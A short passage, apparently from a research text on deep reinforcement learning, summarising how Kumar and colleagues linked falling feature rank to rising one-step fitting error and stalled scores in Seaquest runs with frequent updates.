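Kumar and colleagues have come closest to measuring a growing one-step error, in runs on Seaquest with more frequent updates. As the rank of the features fell, the error in fitting the current targets rose and the score stopped improving. They measured this error on the targets the network was training on, so more data or better coverage would not necessarily have reduced it.
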